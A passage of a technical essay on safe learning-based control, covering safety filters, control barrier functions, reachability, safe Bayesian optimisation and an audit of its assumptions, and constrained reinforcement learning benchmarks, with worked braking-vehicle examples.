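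Other tests measured performance. In a single room, the method used up to 30% less energy for heating and cooling on warm days, and up to 70% less on cooler days, than the existing thermostat. A thermostat is a weak comparison, so these figures don't show how much of the saving came from learning. In a simulation of a jet engine's compressor, the method settled faster than MPC with only the linear model, and performed as well as MPC with the full nonlinear equations. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 seconds for linear MPC and 0.4 seconds for nonlinear MPC. Its advantage over nonlinear MPC was that the engineer didn't have to write down the nonlinear equations.

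In the compressor simulation, Aswani and colleagues derived most of the set W mathematically, from the error of approximating a curve by a straight line, and then added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin for numerical errors. For hardware, they suggest estimating W from how badly the model fits recorded data.

By the end of the decade this was a large field. In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues (2020) sort it into three categories. Most of the research uses recorded data to improve the prediction model, as Aswani and colleagues did. Other methods learn the MPC controller's settings, such as its cost and constraints, by searching for the values that work best in operation. The third category uses MPC to keep a separate learning-based controller within constraints, so it fits reinforcement learning most naturally.

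### Changing an unsafe command as little as possible

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, trace the safety filter to a 1998 design by Seto and colleagues, which switched between a trusted controller and experimental ones so that engineers could tune the latter safely. A modern filter usually solves a small optimisation problem instead of just switching. If the policy outputs u_L in state x, the filter applies the command u that

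minimises ‖u − u_L‖, subject to u ∈ U and f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every allowed w

where U contains the commands the machine can carry out, f gives the next state and S is a safe set. When u_L already meets the conditions, the smallest change is none and the filter passes it on.

The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states that obey the limits. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that hasn't hit an obstacle but is flying towards it too fast to avoid it. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, use an inverted pendulum with a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod. A motor with at most 3 newton-metres of torque has to keep it within 0.3 radians of upright. Gravity pulls it over with a torque of 20 sin θ, which exceeds 3 newton-metres once the angle passes about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is therefore within the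 0.3-radian limit, but it will fall past that limit whatever the motor does.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter exists in principle. It overrides only commands that would take the system out of the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some controller can keep the system safe forever. With this filter in place, the best achievable performance is the same as in the original constrained problem. Designers can therefore optimise the policy with any RL algorithm, even one that ignores safety.

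Real filters fall short of this in two ways. Engineers can rarely compute the maximal safe set exactly. Wabersich and colleagues also point out that a filter would ideally minimise the total change over the whole run, but this requires knowing the policy's future commands, so practical filters minimise only the change at the current step.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 11 m away. Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop and has one metre to spare. Its safety filter acts every 0.1 seconds.

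The learned policy outputs +2 m/s², a command to speed up. One step later the vehicle would be moving at 10.2 m/s with 9.99 m left, but stopping from that speed takes 10.40 m, so the filter rejects the command. For any other acceleration a, the speed after one step is 10 + 0.1a and the remaining distance is 10 − 0.005a. The vehicle can still stop if

(10 + 0.1a)²/10 ≤ 10 − 0.005a

which simplifies to 0.205a + 0.001a² ≤ 0. The largest a that satisfies this is 0, so the filter replaces +2 with 0. The vehicle coasts for one step and uses up its spare metre. From then on the filter allows only full braking, and the vehicle stops exactly at the wall.

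The safe set here contains every combination of distance d and speed v with v² ≤ 10d. A line of school physics is enough to find it for a vehicle this simple. For other machines, engineers have three main ways to construct the safe set or avoid constructing it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. At every state in the set, some available command must satisfy

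dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the system can't leave.

For the vehicle, h = d − v²/10 works, where h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Its rate of change under acceleration u is −v(1 + u/5), so the condition becomes u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). With h = 1 and v = 10, setting α to 10 per second gives u ≤ 0, the same answer as before. With α at 1 per second, the filter would already brake at 4.5 m/s². Lowering α makes interventions smoother but also makes them start earlier, so the policy runs unmodified for less time.

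For most machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so at each step the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program, which computers do very quickly. Finding h is harder. The distance d itself does not work, because braking does not instantly change the rate at which d shrinks. The simple candidate h = 0.5d − v works for a vehicle that never exceeds 10 m/s, but at that speed it requires 20 m of clear road, twice the braking distance.

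The only methods Wabersich and Zeilinger knew of for designing barrier functions under given limits were approximate and used ellipsoids or polynomials. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) add that it is hard to ensure the quadratic program has a solution when commands are limited, as braking commands always are.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set directly. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the wall. The method looks for V(x), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best from x onwards. The maximal safe set contains exactly the states where V(x) ≥ 0. In the form that Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, present, V solves

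min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and t runs backwards from zero, so more negative values cover a longer future. The first term keeps V from exceeding the current margin, and the second assumes the best available command. With disturbances, the calculation becomes a game in which the disturbance always takes the worst value for the controller.

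For the braking vehicle, the best command is full braking, so V = d − v²/10, the same function as the barrier. In general V has no such formula, and engineers compute it on a grid of states before the machine starts. With 100 grid points per variable, the vehicle's two variables require 10,000 points, and a quadrotor model with 12 state variables would require 10²⁴.

An exact solution is as permissive as its model allows. But a filter that switches to emergency action only at the edge of the safe set can be abrupt. Wabersich and colleagues demonstrated this on the pendulum, using a simpler safe set and a desired command that varied between full torque in each direction for six seconds. The switching filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the motor command fluctuated rapidly near the boundary. They addressed the fluctuation with a barrier function and the small size of the safe set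 with reachability and predictive filters.

### Predictive filters

At each step, a predictive filter looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's command, obeys all limits, and ends in a small set that the designer already knows to be safe. This avoids computing a large safe set. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) treats a learned command as certified if such a plan exists. It uses a robust formulation to prove that a linear system with bounded disturbances satisfies its constraints at all times.

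Their nonlinear version adds a fallback for when the optimiser finds no new plan. The filter then follows the rest of the last good plan towards the safe set, re-solving over a shrinking horizon, and a simple controller takes over once the system arrives. The last good plan thus serves as the certificate until the filter finds another. This version also uses a model inferred from data, and its guarantee holds only with a probability that the designer chooses.

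For the vehicle, the known safe set could be the states in which it is stopped short of the wall. Coasting for one step and then braking to a halt takes 21 steps, so the filter needs a horizon of at least 21 steps to allow the command of 0. With a horizon of ten steps, it could never find a plan for a vehicle moving faster than 5 m/s, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. A longer horizon makes the filter less restrictive, but the computer then has to solve a larger problem in the same tenth of a second.

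| | Barrier function | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for safety | h ≥ 0, and some command keeps dh/dt ≥ −αh | V ≥ 0 | a plan within limits that ends in a known safe set |
| Work before use | finding h, with no general method | grows exponentially with the number of state variables | finding a small safe set |
| Work at each step | small | small | a full planning problem |
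| Source of extra caution | poor choice of h or α | none if the solution is exact | short horizon, small final set |

Model predictive shielding is related to the predictive filter but needs less computation, and uses one fixed backup policy, such as full braking. Before applying a learned command, it simulates the backup policy from the state the command would lead to, and allows the command only if the backup reaches a known safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) puts this method, a barrier-function version and a third method called gatekeeper into a common framework, and compares them by the sets of states on which each filter stays inactive.

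### If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the brakes in the example deliver only 4 m/s². The vehicle coasts for the first step as before, then brakes fully over the last 10 m. After one step of braking, it is moving at 9.6 m/s with 9.02 m left, but its stopping distance under the filter's model is 9.22 m. No command passes the check, so the filter can only keep braking, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s (v² = 100 − 2 × 4 × 10 = 20). The theorem still holds because it covers only vehicles whose brakes deliver 5 m/s².

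The most obvious machine learning objection is that the guarantee depends on a model, and RL is attractive precisely where nobody has a good one. Control theorists concede this dependence. Wabersich and colleagues state that all three constructions rely on a mathematical model, and that deriving and verifying such models is among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that correct optimisation is not enough without fresh state estimates that have justified error bounds. In the braking example, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by a metre, which is the whole margin.

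Hsu and colleagues reply to a related complaint, that people who want guarantees are demanding "absolute safety". They call this a misinterpretation, because a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failure. Engineers call these conditions an operational design domain. On this view, the crash with weak brakes falls outside the domain, and the designer's job is to make the domain wide enough.

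The model also doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the bound on its error is true. A designer who is only confident that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² can plan for 4. The vehicle then needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the filter would have intervened before the vehicle got within 11 m at that speed. But this lowers the highest permitted speed by about 11% at every distance, for example from 22.4 to 20 m/s at 50 m.

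Hsu and colleagues observe that one can always find a true bound. A model that allows any next state is consistent with every possible recording, but it's useless because no command is safe under it. The designer must therefore choose a bound wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, and no theorem about the controller can settle that choice. I think the reply answers the charge of demanding absolute safety but leaves much of the objection about models unanswered. The evidence for the bound has to come from brake tests and weather records, the kind of evidence the theorem was supposed to improve on.

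Safety filters are still useful because testing a filter on its own is usually much easier than testing a learned policy in every situation it might meet, and the test result stays valid when engineers retrain the policy.

### Learned safe sets in 2025 and 2026

Another objection is that safe sets scale badly. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for AI-assisted motor racing, acknowledges that building filters can be computationally challenging for systems with many state variables and complex dynamics. Control theorists have increasingly responded by using machine learning to learn the safe set itself. Choi and colleagues, for example, work on building safe sets directly from recorded trajectories, using bounds on how the state can change instead of an exact model.

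In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) worked with the Unitree Z1, a six-joint robot arm. They trained a neural network to estimate, for each position of the arm and direction of movement, the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. Generating the training data took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine for four moving joints, and about 72 hours for five.

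A learned set is only approximately invariant, and Lunardi and colleagues state that an approximation loses all the safety guarantees. They checked 100,000 states near the edge of each set, where violations are most likely. For 0.91% of the states in the four-joint set and 0.72% in the five-joint set, their solver found no way to satisfy the invariance condition. These rates may slightly overstate the problem, since a solver can miss a solution that exists. But recursive feasibility requires the condition to hold everywhere in the set, so even a very small true failure rate breaks the proof.

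Researchers can try to certify a learned set after training. They can bound how fast the network's output can change, but these bounds are often far too conservative. They can also search exhaustively for counterexamples, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Lunardi and colleagues proved that some MPC schemes remain safe under a weaker requirement, where the state can leave the set as long as it can return within a limited number of steps. Under their weakest condition, the share of failing states fell to 0.02% for four joints and 0.07% for five. They say that computing such sets exactly is as hard as before and that they can't guarantee their theorems' assumptions hold in practice.

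The paper also corrects an error in the group's 2024 proof. It had implicitly assumed that the same predicted state meets the safety constraint each time the controller replans, which isn't generally true. The corrected theorem requires a stricter kind of set. Published proofs therefore need checking too, although a reader can find this kind of mistake without running the robot.

In their hardware test, the arm followed a box held by a person who deliberately led it towards obstacles, and it broke no limits. However, friction in the joints would have interfered with feedback, so the planner used its own earlier predictions instead of the arm's measured position. The computation was nearly fast enough for real use, with 92% of cycles finishing within the 10-millisecond step, but the test is weaker evidence about how the scheme would correct for disturbances.

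### The price of caution

The remaining objection is that provably safe machines are too conservative to be useful. Hsu and colleagues agree that it is easy to find a safe set but hard to find a large one. A robot can avoid every collision by never moving, but then it does no useful work. They recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit ramp because they couldn't find a provably safe gap in moderately busy traffic. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) similarly criticizes earlier practical demonstrations, many of which used small or nearly linear systems and kept them in conservative regions. It uses car racing as a test because drivers have to work close to the physical limits.

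According to *Safety with Agency*, some researchers have tried to make safety filters less cautious by adjusting a filter's domain as the robot becomes more or less certain about what a person will do. The paper argues that these methods have no clearly defined domain and often fail more. Its own filter still uses safety analysis based on reachability and barrier functions, and is designed to change the human driver's actions as little as possible.

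Lunardi and colleagues put numbers on the trade-off in 400 simulated tasks per controller, where the arm had to reach a target near a ball and the ground:

- A controller with no terminal safe set failed in almost 70% of tasks when it planned only 15 steps ahead.
- A controller that had to plan to be at a standstill by the end of its horizon never failed. Its safe set was trivial to prove, but its cost was always more than 30% above the best achievable.
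- Controllers with the learned safe set and an emergency stop had costs about 15% to 18% above the best with a 45-step horizon. The most reliable of them failed in under 2% of tasks once the designers had shrunk the set by more than 30%.

Safety constraints did not always worsen performance. The controllers with learned safe sets performed slightly better than the one with no terminal safe set, which often overshot the target, although this comparison covers only tasks that every controller completed. But the only controller that never failed was the slow one, which used a simple, exactly known safe set.

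## Probabilistic guarantees and an audit of their assumptions

Robust predictive control can guarantee that a machine stays within a hard limit, but engineers must bound the model's error before the machine moves. Other methods estimate the error from data collected as the machine runs, so the region considered safe can grow during learning. In exchange, the designer accepts a chance constraint, which allows a small probability of failure, such as 1%, over the whole learning process.

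### A prediction with an error band

Most of these methods use a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at any input and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The common squared exponential kernel is

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²)

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

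Suppose engineers are tuning one controller setting, a, on the vehicle that stops in front of a wall. Let f(a) be the closest the vehicle comes to the wall in a test run with that setting, which must be at least 0.5 m. Before any test, the GP predicts 0 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. A test at a = 1.0 then gives 1.5 m. Ignoring measurement noise, the prediction μ and standard deviation σ become

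μ(a) = 1.5 · k(a, 1.0) and σ(a) = √(1 − k(a, 1.0)²)

With ℓ = 0.5, the GP predicts 1.385 m at a = 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.385 m. The error band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets its width. With β = 2, the bottom of the band is about 0.62 m, so the setting counts as safe. With β = 3, the bottom is about 0.23 m, so it counts as unsafe on the same data. The classification changes at β ≈ 2.3.

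### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt around such a band. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an unknown function in few trials by using a model to choose each one. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. Start from at least one setting that the engineers already know to be safe.
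2. Fit the GP to all results so far and compute the error band.
3. Find the settings where the bottom of the band clears the limit. The original version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast f can change. It adds a setting a′ to the safe set if some safe setting a has a lower bound of at least 0.5 + L·|a − a′|. A popular variant drops L and checks the band at a′ directly, as the example above does.
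4. Within the safe set, mark the settings that might turn out to be the best and those whose results might enlarge the set.
5. Try the marked setting with the widest band, then return to step 2.

In the example with β = 2, the algorithm may try 1.2 but not 1.4, where the bottom of the band is −0.29 m. If the trial at 1.2 gives 1.3 m, the bottom of the band at 1.4 rises to 0.54 m, and the algorithm adds 1.4 to the safe set.

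Sui and colleagues proved that the search converges to the best setting it can reach safely. They tested it on synthetic data, movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. The safety guarantee requires the band to contain the true function at every setting and every step at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. In a modern form of the theorem, a sufficient width is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

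where R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and K contains the kernel values between the settings tried so far. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel defines. For a function built from kernel bumps, f(a) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(a, aᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ). Tall bumps and rapid swings make it large.

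For exact measurements, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a sharper bound that amounts to β = √(B² − N²), where N is the norm of the GP's own prediction. In the vehicle example, the prediction is a single bump of height 1.5, so N = 1.5. A width of β = 2 is then correct if B is 2.5, and β = 3 is correct if B is about 3.35. A function with norm 3.35 can pass through the measured 1.5 m at a = 1.0 and drop to 0.23 m at a = 1.2. The measurement shows that the true function's norm is at least 1.5, and more data would raise this lower limit, but no amount of data would set an upper limit.

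### Error bands and Lyapunov functions

SafeOpt scores whole test runs, so someone must reset the machine after each trial, and the resulting controller suits only one task. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) applied the error band to the machine's motion instead. They write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the engineer's model and g is that model's unknown error, which the GP learns.

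Safety here means staying inside the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the system back to its target. Given a Lyapunov function v, all states with v(x) ≤ c belong to this region if v falls at the next step from every one of them except the target. Since the next state is uncertain, the algorithm requires v to fall for every next state within the band. With v = x², for example, a state of 1 passes if its next value lies between 0.64 and 0.96, because v falls from 1 to at most about 0.92. It fails if the band extends to 1.04, because v could then rise.

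A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid and requires an extra margin to cover the gaps between grid points. If the check succeeds throughout the set v(x) ≤ c, and the band contains the true dynamics everywhere with probability 1 − δ, then the set lies inside the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm takes its next measurement where the band is widest, considering only actions that keep the system inside the region. It then refits the GP, improves the policy and looks for a larger c. Another theorem states that an idealised version eventually explores about as far as would be possible if the dynamics inside the safe set were already known to within a small error.

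In the experiment, a motor balanced a simulated pendulum upright but was too weak to recover it from large angles. The engineer's model used too low a mass and left out friction. Starting from a controller that worked only near upright, the algorithm trained a small neural network policy. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

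The experiment used a different algorithm from the one in the theorems. Finding the policy with the largest safe region is intractable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used an approximate method and gave up the exploration guarantee. They also fixed β at 2 because the theoretical bands were too conservative for efficient learning. They state that this gives a high-probability check for each state separately. The safety theorem needs a check that holds for all states jointly, since a single state from which v rises can invalidate the region. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method worked on one simulated pendulum, where the true region was available for comparison, but it does not test the 1 − δ guarantee.

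### The 2024 audit

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every implementation in the SafeOpt literature had made the same substitution, replacing the theorem's β with a heuristic. They name five papers that used constants of 2, 3 or 4, including *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied SafeOpt to drones. Sebastian Trimpe, who co-wrote the audit, had also co-written two of the five papers, so the audit was partly self-criticism.

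They first tested the band itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. With β = 2, the true function left the band at some point for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. According to the paper, the data came from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band. This makes the test severe, but the theorem's guarantee applies everywhere on the interval.

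They then ran the search algorithms on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The true norm was again 10. The performance score is 100% when the algorithm finds the function's maximum and 0% at the safety limit.

| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
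| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Theorem's β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Theorem's β, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Theorem's β, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (the proposed repair) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 comes from the worst of the 100 functions and is about seven times the average. The worst case matters because the theorem's limit of 1% applies to every function that meets its assumptions. With B = 2.5, the average is below 1%, but an engineer whose machine resembles the worst function would see violations in 13% of runs.

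The table also shows why implementers chose a constant. With a norm of 10, the theorem's β is always above 10, more than five times the usual 2. In the vehicle example, B = 10 would limit the first step to about 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for β = 2. In the audit, nearly a third of runs with the correct bound could not start.

Fiedler and colleagues consider the norm bound the deeper problem. They found that none of the many mathematical characterisations of the norm, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, lets engineers turn what they realistically know into a number. A high guess makes the algorithm get stuck, and nobody knows which values count as high.

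Setting the GP's length scale four times too long also caused violations, even with the theorem's formula for β. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### When the proof and the experiment concern different algorithms

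Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt in practice produces "cautious" behaviour, not hard safety. They acknowledge its record on real drones and robots, which a defender of β = 2 could cite. An engineer could also adjust β until violations stop, but Fiedler and colleagues respond that SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one violation is unacceptable, which rules out a trial period. Where some crashes are acceptable, other algorithms that tolerate them learn faster.

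For control theorists, a proof therefore doesn't apply to an experiment in the same paper if the two used different values of β. The experiment then only measures performance, often with far fewer trials than a machine learning benchmark. Mestres and colleagues disclosed a similar gap in their robot tests, but readers of other papers may have to look for the value of β in the experimental section and ask where B came from.

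But the audit gives machine learning researchers little reason to trust testing alone. The same constant caused no trouble on some functions and frequent violations on others, so a few demonstrations could easily have succeeded without revealing the problem. Fiedler and colleagues could count violations only because they had written the functions themselves, whereas an engineer tuning a real machine doesn't have the true function. Published benchmark scores can also be hard to reproduce.

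### A repair based on slope

Fiedler and colleagues proposed two repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt uses the theorem's β in the code, which restores the guarantee but still needs B. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) removes the GP from the safety check. After a trial at a gives the measurement y, LoSBO adds a setting a′ to the safe set if

y − E − L·|a − a′| ≥ h

where E bounds the measurement noise, L bounds the slope of f and h is the safety limit. The proof takes two lines. The true value at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·|a − a′| on the way to a′. The GP still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a poor β can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. If the bounds are true, the guarantee holds with certainty.

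In the vehicle example, take y = 1.5 m, E = 0.1 m and h = 0.5 m. If the distance to the wall changes by at most 4 m per unit of a, every setting up to 1.225 is safe, including 1.2. If it can change by as much as 5 m per unit, the limit is 1.18 and 1.2 is unsafe. The engineer still has to supply this bound on the slope, but the slope has a physical meaning, and they may be able to derive the bound from physics or a detailed simulation.

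LoSBO had no violations in a million runs and performed best. For these runs, though, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. The result confirms that LoSBO is safe when L is right, but doesn't show that engineers can find L for an unknown machine. Estimating L from trials is circular, because those trials must already be safe. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

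Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In their example, a system's state is multiplied by *a* at each step. The system settles at *a* = 0.9999 and diverges at *a* = 1.0001, so performance changes most steeply at the edge of safety. A bound on the slope over the whole range would be enormous, so LoSBO would take tiny steps.

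### Replies and improvements in 2025 and 2026

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, computes their norms, and uses one of the largest as B. They prove that this B is large enough with high probability if the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution. They acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function.

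In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in two cases, well within the permitted 10%. But these functions were also random combinations of kernel bumps, so the test favoured the assumption. The algorithm tuned a real pendulum's balancing controller in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. In simulation, SafeOpt often broke the limits when the guessed norm was small, while a large guess mostly made it too cautious or stopped it early.

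Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm differently, by sampling the function on finer and finer grids, tracking how the norm of the fitted curve grows, and extrapolating to its final value. This requires exact measurements and safe access to the function, so it suits a function that a computer can evaluate at will, such as a predictive controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation, but not a machine that might crash during sampling. They write that the problem of estimating the norm is now well known in learning-based control but has no general solution yet.

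Other researchers have proposed different guarantees. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts β after each trial according to whether the trial broke the limit, aiming to control the rate of violations instead of preventing them all. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration separately, a weaker guarantee than safety over the whole search.

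Theorists have also improved the bands. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band for functions with several outputs, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends SafeOpt's bands to more general kinds of noise. A tighter formula makes engineers less tempted to substitute a constant, but it doesn't give them the norm.

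New theorems often still take the norm bound as given. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes that B is known. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) does too, and suggests adding a suitable margin to a lower bound estimated from data. In the vehicle example, the lower bound is 1.5, and the setting of 1.2 goes from safe to unsafe once the margin exceeds about 1.25. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) states that finding tighter certified bounds on the norm "remains an open problem".

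In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) restated the audit for control engineers and concluded that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on a norm bound. Practice seems to have changed little. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 hardware studies in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* and reported that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3. Menn and Trimpe also co-authored this review, so it is not an independent check on the audit. But it cites a 2019 application in which Wischnewski and colleagues had already reported safety violations caused by wrong GP settings.

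## Benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning

Robust predictive control and safe Bayesian optimisation both require someone to supply a bound before the machine moves. Most safe RL research does not use such a bound. Instead, a simulator counts the unsafe steps, and researchers set a limit on the average count and compare methods by how much reward they earn within that limit.

### A price on violations

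The Lagrangian method is a simple and common way to solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of safe RL. It turns the limit on expected cost into a price. Let J_r be a policy's average reward per run, J_c its average number of violating steps and d the limit. The learner then maximises

J_r − λ·(J_c − d)

where λ is the price of one violating step. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the price:

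λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_c − d))

The Lagrange multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit, falls when they are below it, and never becomes negative. The step size α sets how fast it changes.

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives back and forth past a wall all day, and cutting through the half-metre safety margin saves time. A policy that spends x steps per run inside the margin earns 2x − x²/100 extra points. With no price, the best x is 100. At a price of λ, it is 100 − 50λ. With a limit of 25 and α = 0.024, the updates go as follows:

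| Round | Price λ | Violating steps per run | Steps over the limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 10 | −15 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 28 | 3 | 1.512 |
| 4 | 1.512 | 24.4 | −0.6 | 1.498 |

The penalty is approaching 1.5, where the best policy has exactly 25 violating steps. The table assumes that the learner finds the best policy for each new penalty immediately. Real algorithms change the policy only a little between updates, so each change in the penalty is based on the behaviour of a policy that has not fully adapted to the previous one.

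A control engineer would recognise the Lagrange multiplier as integral control, because it is a running sum of past errors and can overshoot in the same way. If α were twice as large, the multiplier in this example would never settle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control in 2020. Their variant, as described in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), sets the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard tool in industrial control that also responds to the current error and its rate of change.

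The limit holds only once the penalty weight has settled, and in the first round the vehicle spent 100 steps in the margin on every run. The method also works badly with a limit of zero, because violations can't be negative and so the penalty weight can never fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that results then depend heavily on the initial weight.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

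Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to respect the limit, including the early ones. Their algorithm, CPO, computes a new price from scratch at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within d and which differs from the current policy by at most δ, on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so the theorem leaves room for error:

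J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

The costs here are discounted by γ, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that can result from letting the new policy choose one action in any one state.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the constraint is approximately satisfied, and the violation it allows can be large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, even for a vehicle that never leaves the margin. With a limit of 25, the theorem's bound exceeds 100 once ε is above about 0.054, so it no longer rules out any behavior. The theorem also limits only the average cost.

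Achiam and colleagues explain that a fully guaranteed update might take very small steps, and that their code only approximates the update in the theorem. When errors push the policy over the cost limit, CPO updates the policy only to reduce cost until it is back within the limit.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. A fixed penalty did worse. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to massive violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

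### A research agenda and its toy worlds

García and Fernández surveyed safe RL in 2015 and divided its methods into those that change what the learner optimises, as a CMDP does, and those that change how it explores, for example by using a teacher's demonstrations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration as one of five research problems for the machine learning community.

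Amodei and colleagues start with the example of a robot helicopter. Engineers can program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anybody could list everything that might go wrong for a program that runs a power grid. Some of the remedies they discuss closely resemble the safety filter. One allows exploration only where a trusted policy could still recover, so the helicopter may dive as long as it can pull out in time. They also point out a link between robust control and letting a learner explore freely inside a region known to be safe.

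"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm but clever ones can predict the danger. It called for varied dangers because a system can overfit to one particular kind of catastrophe.

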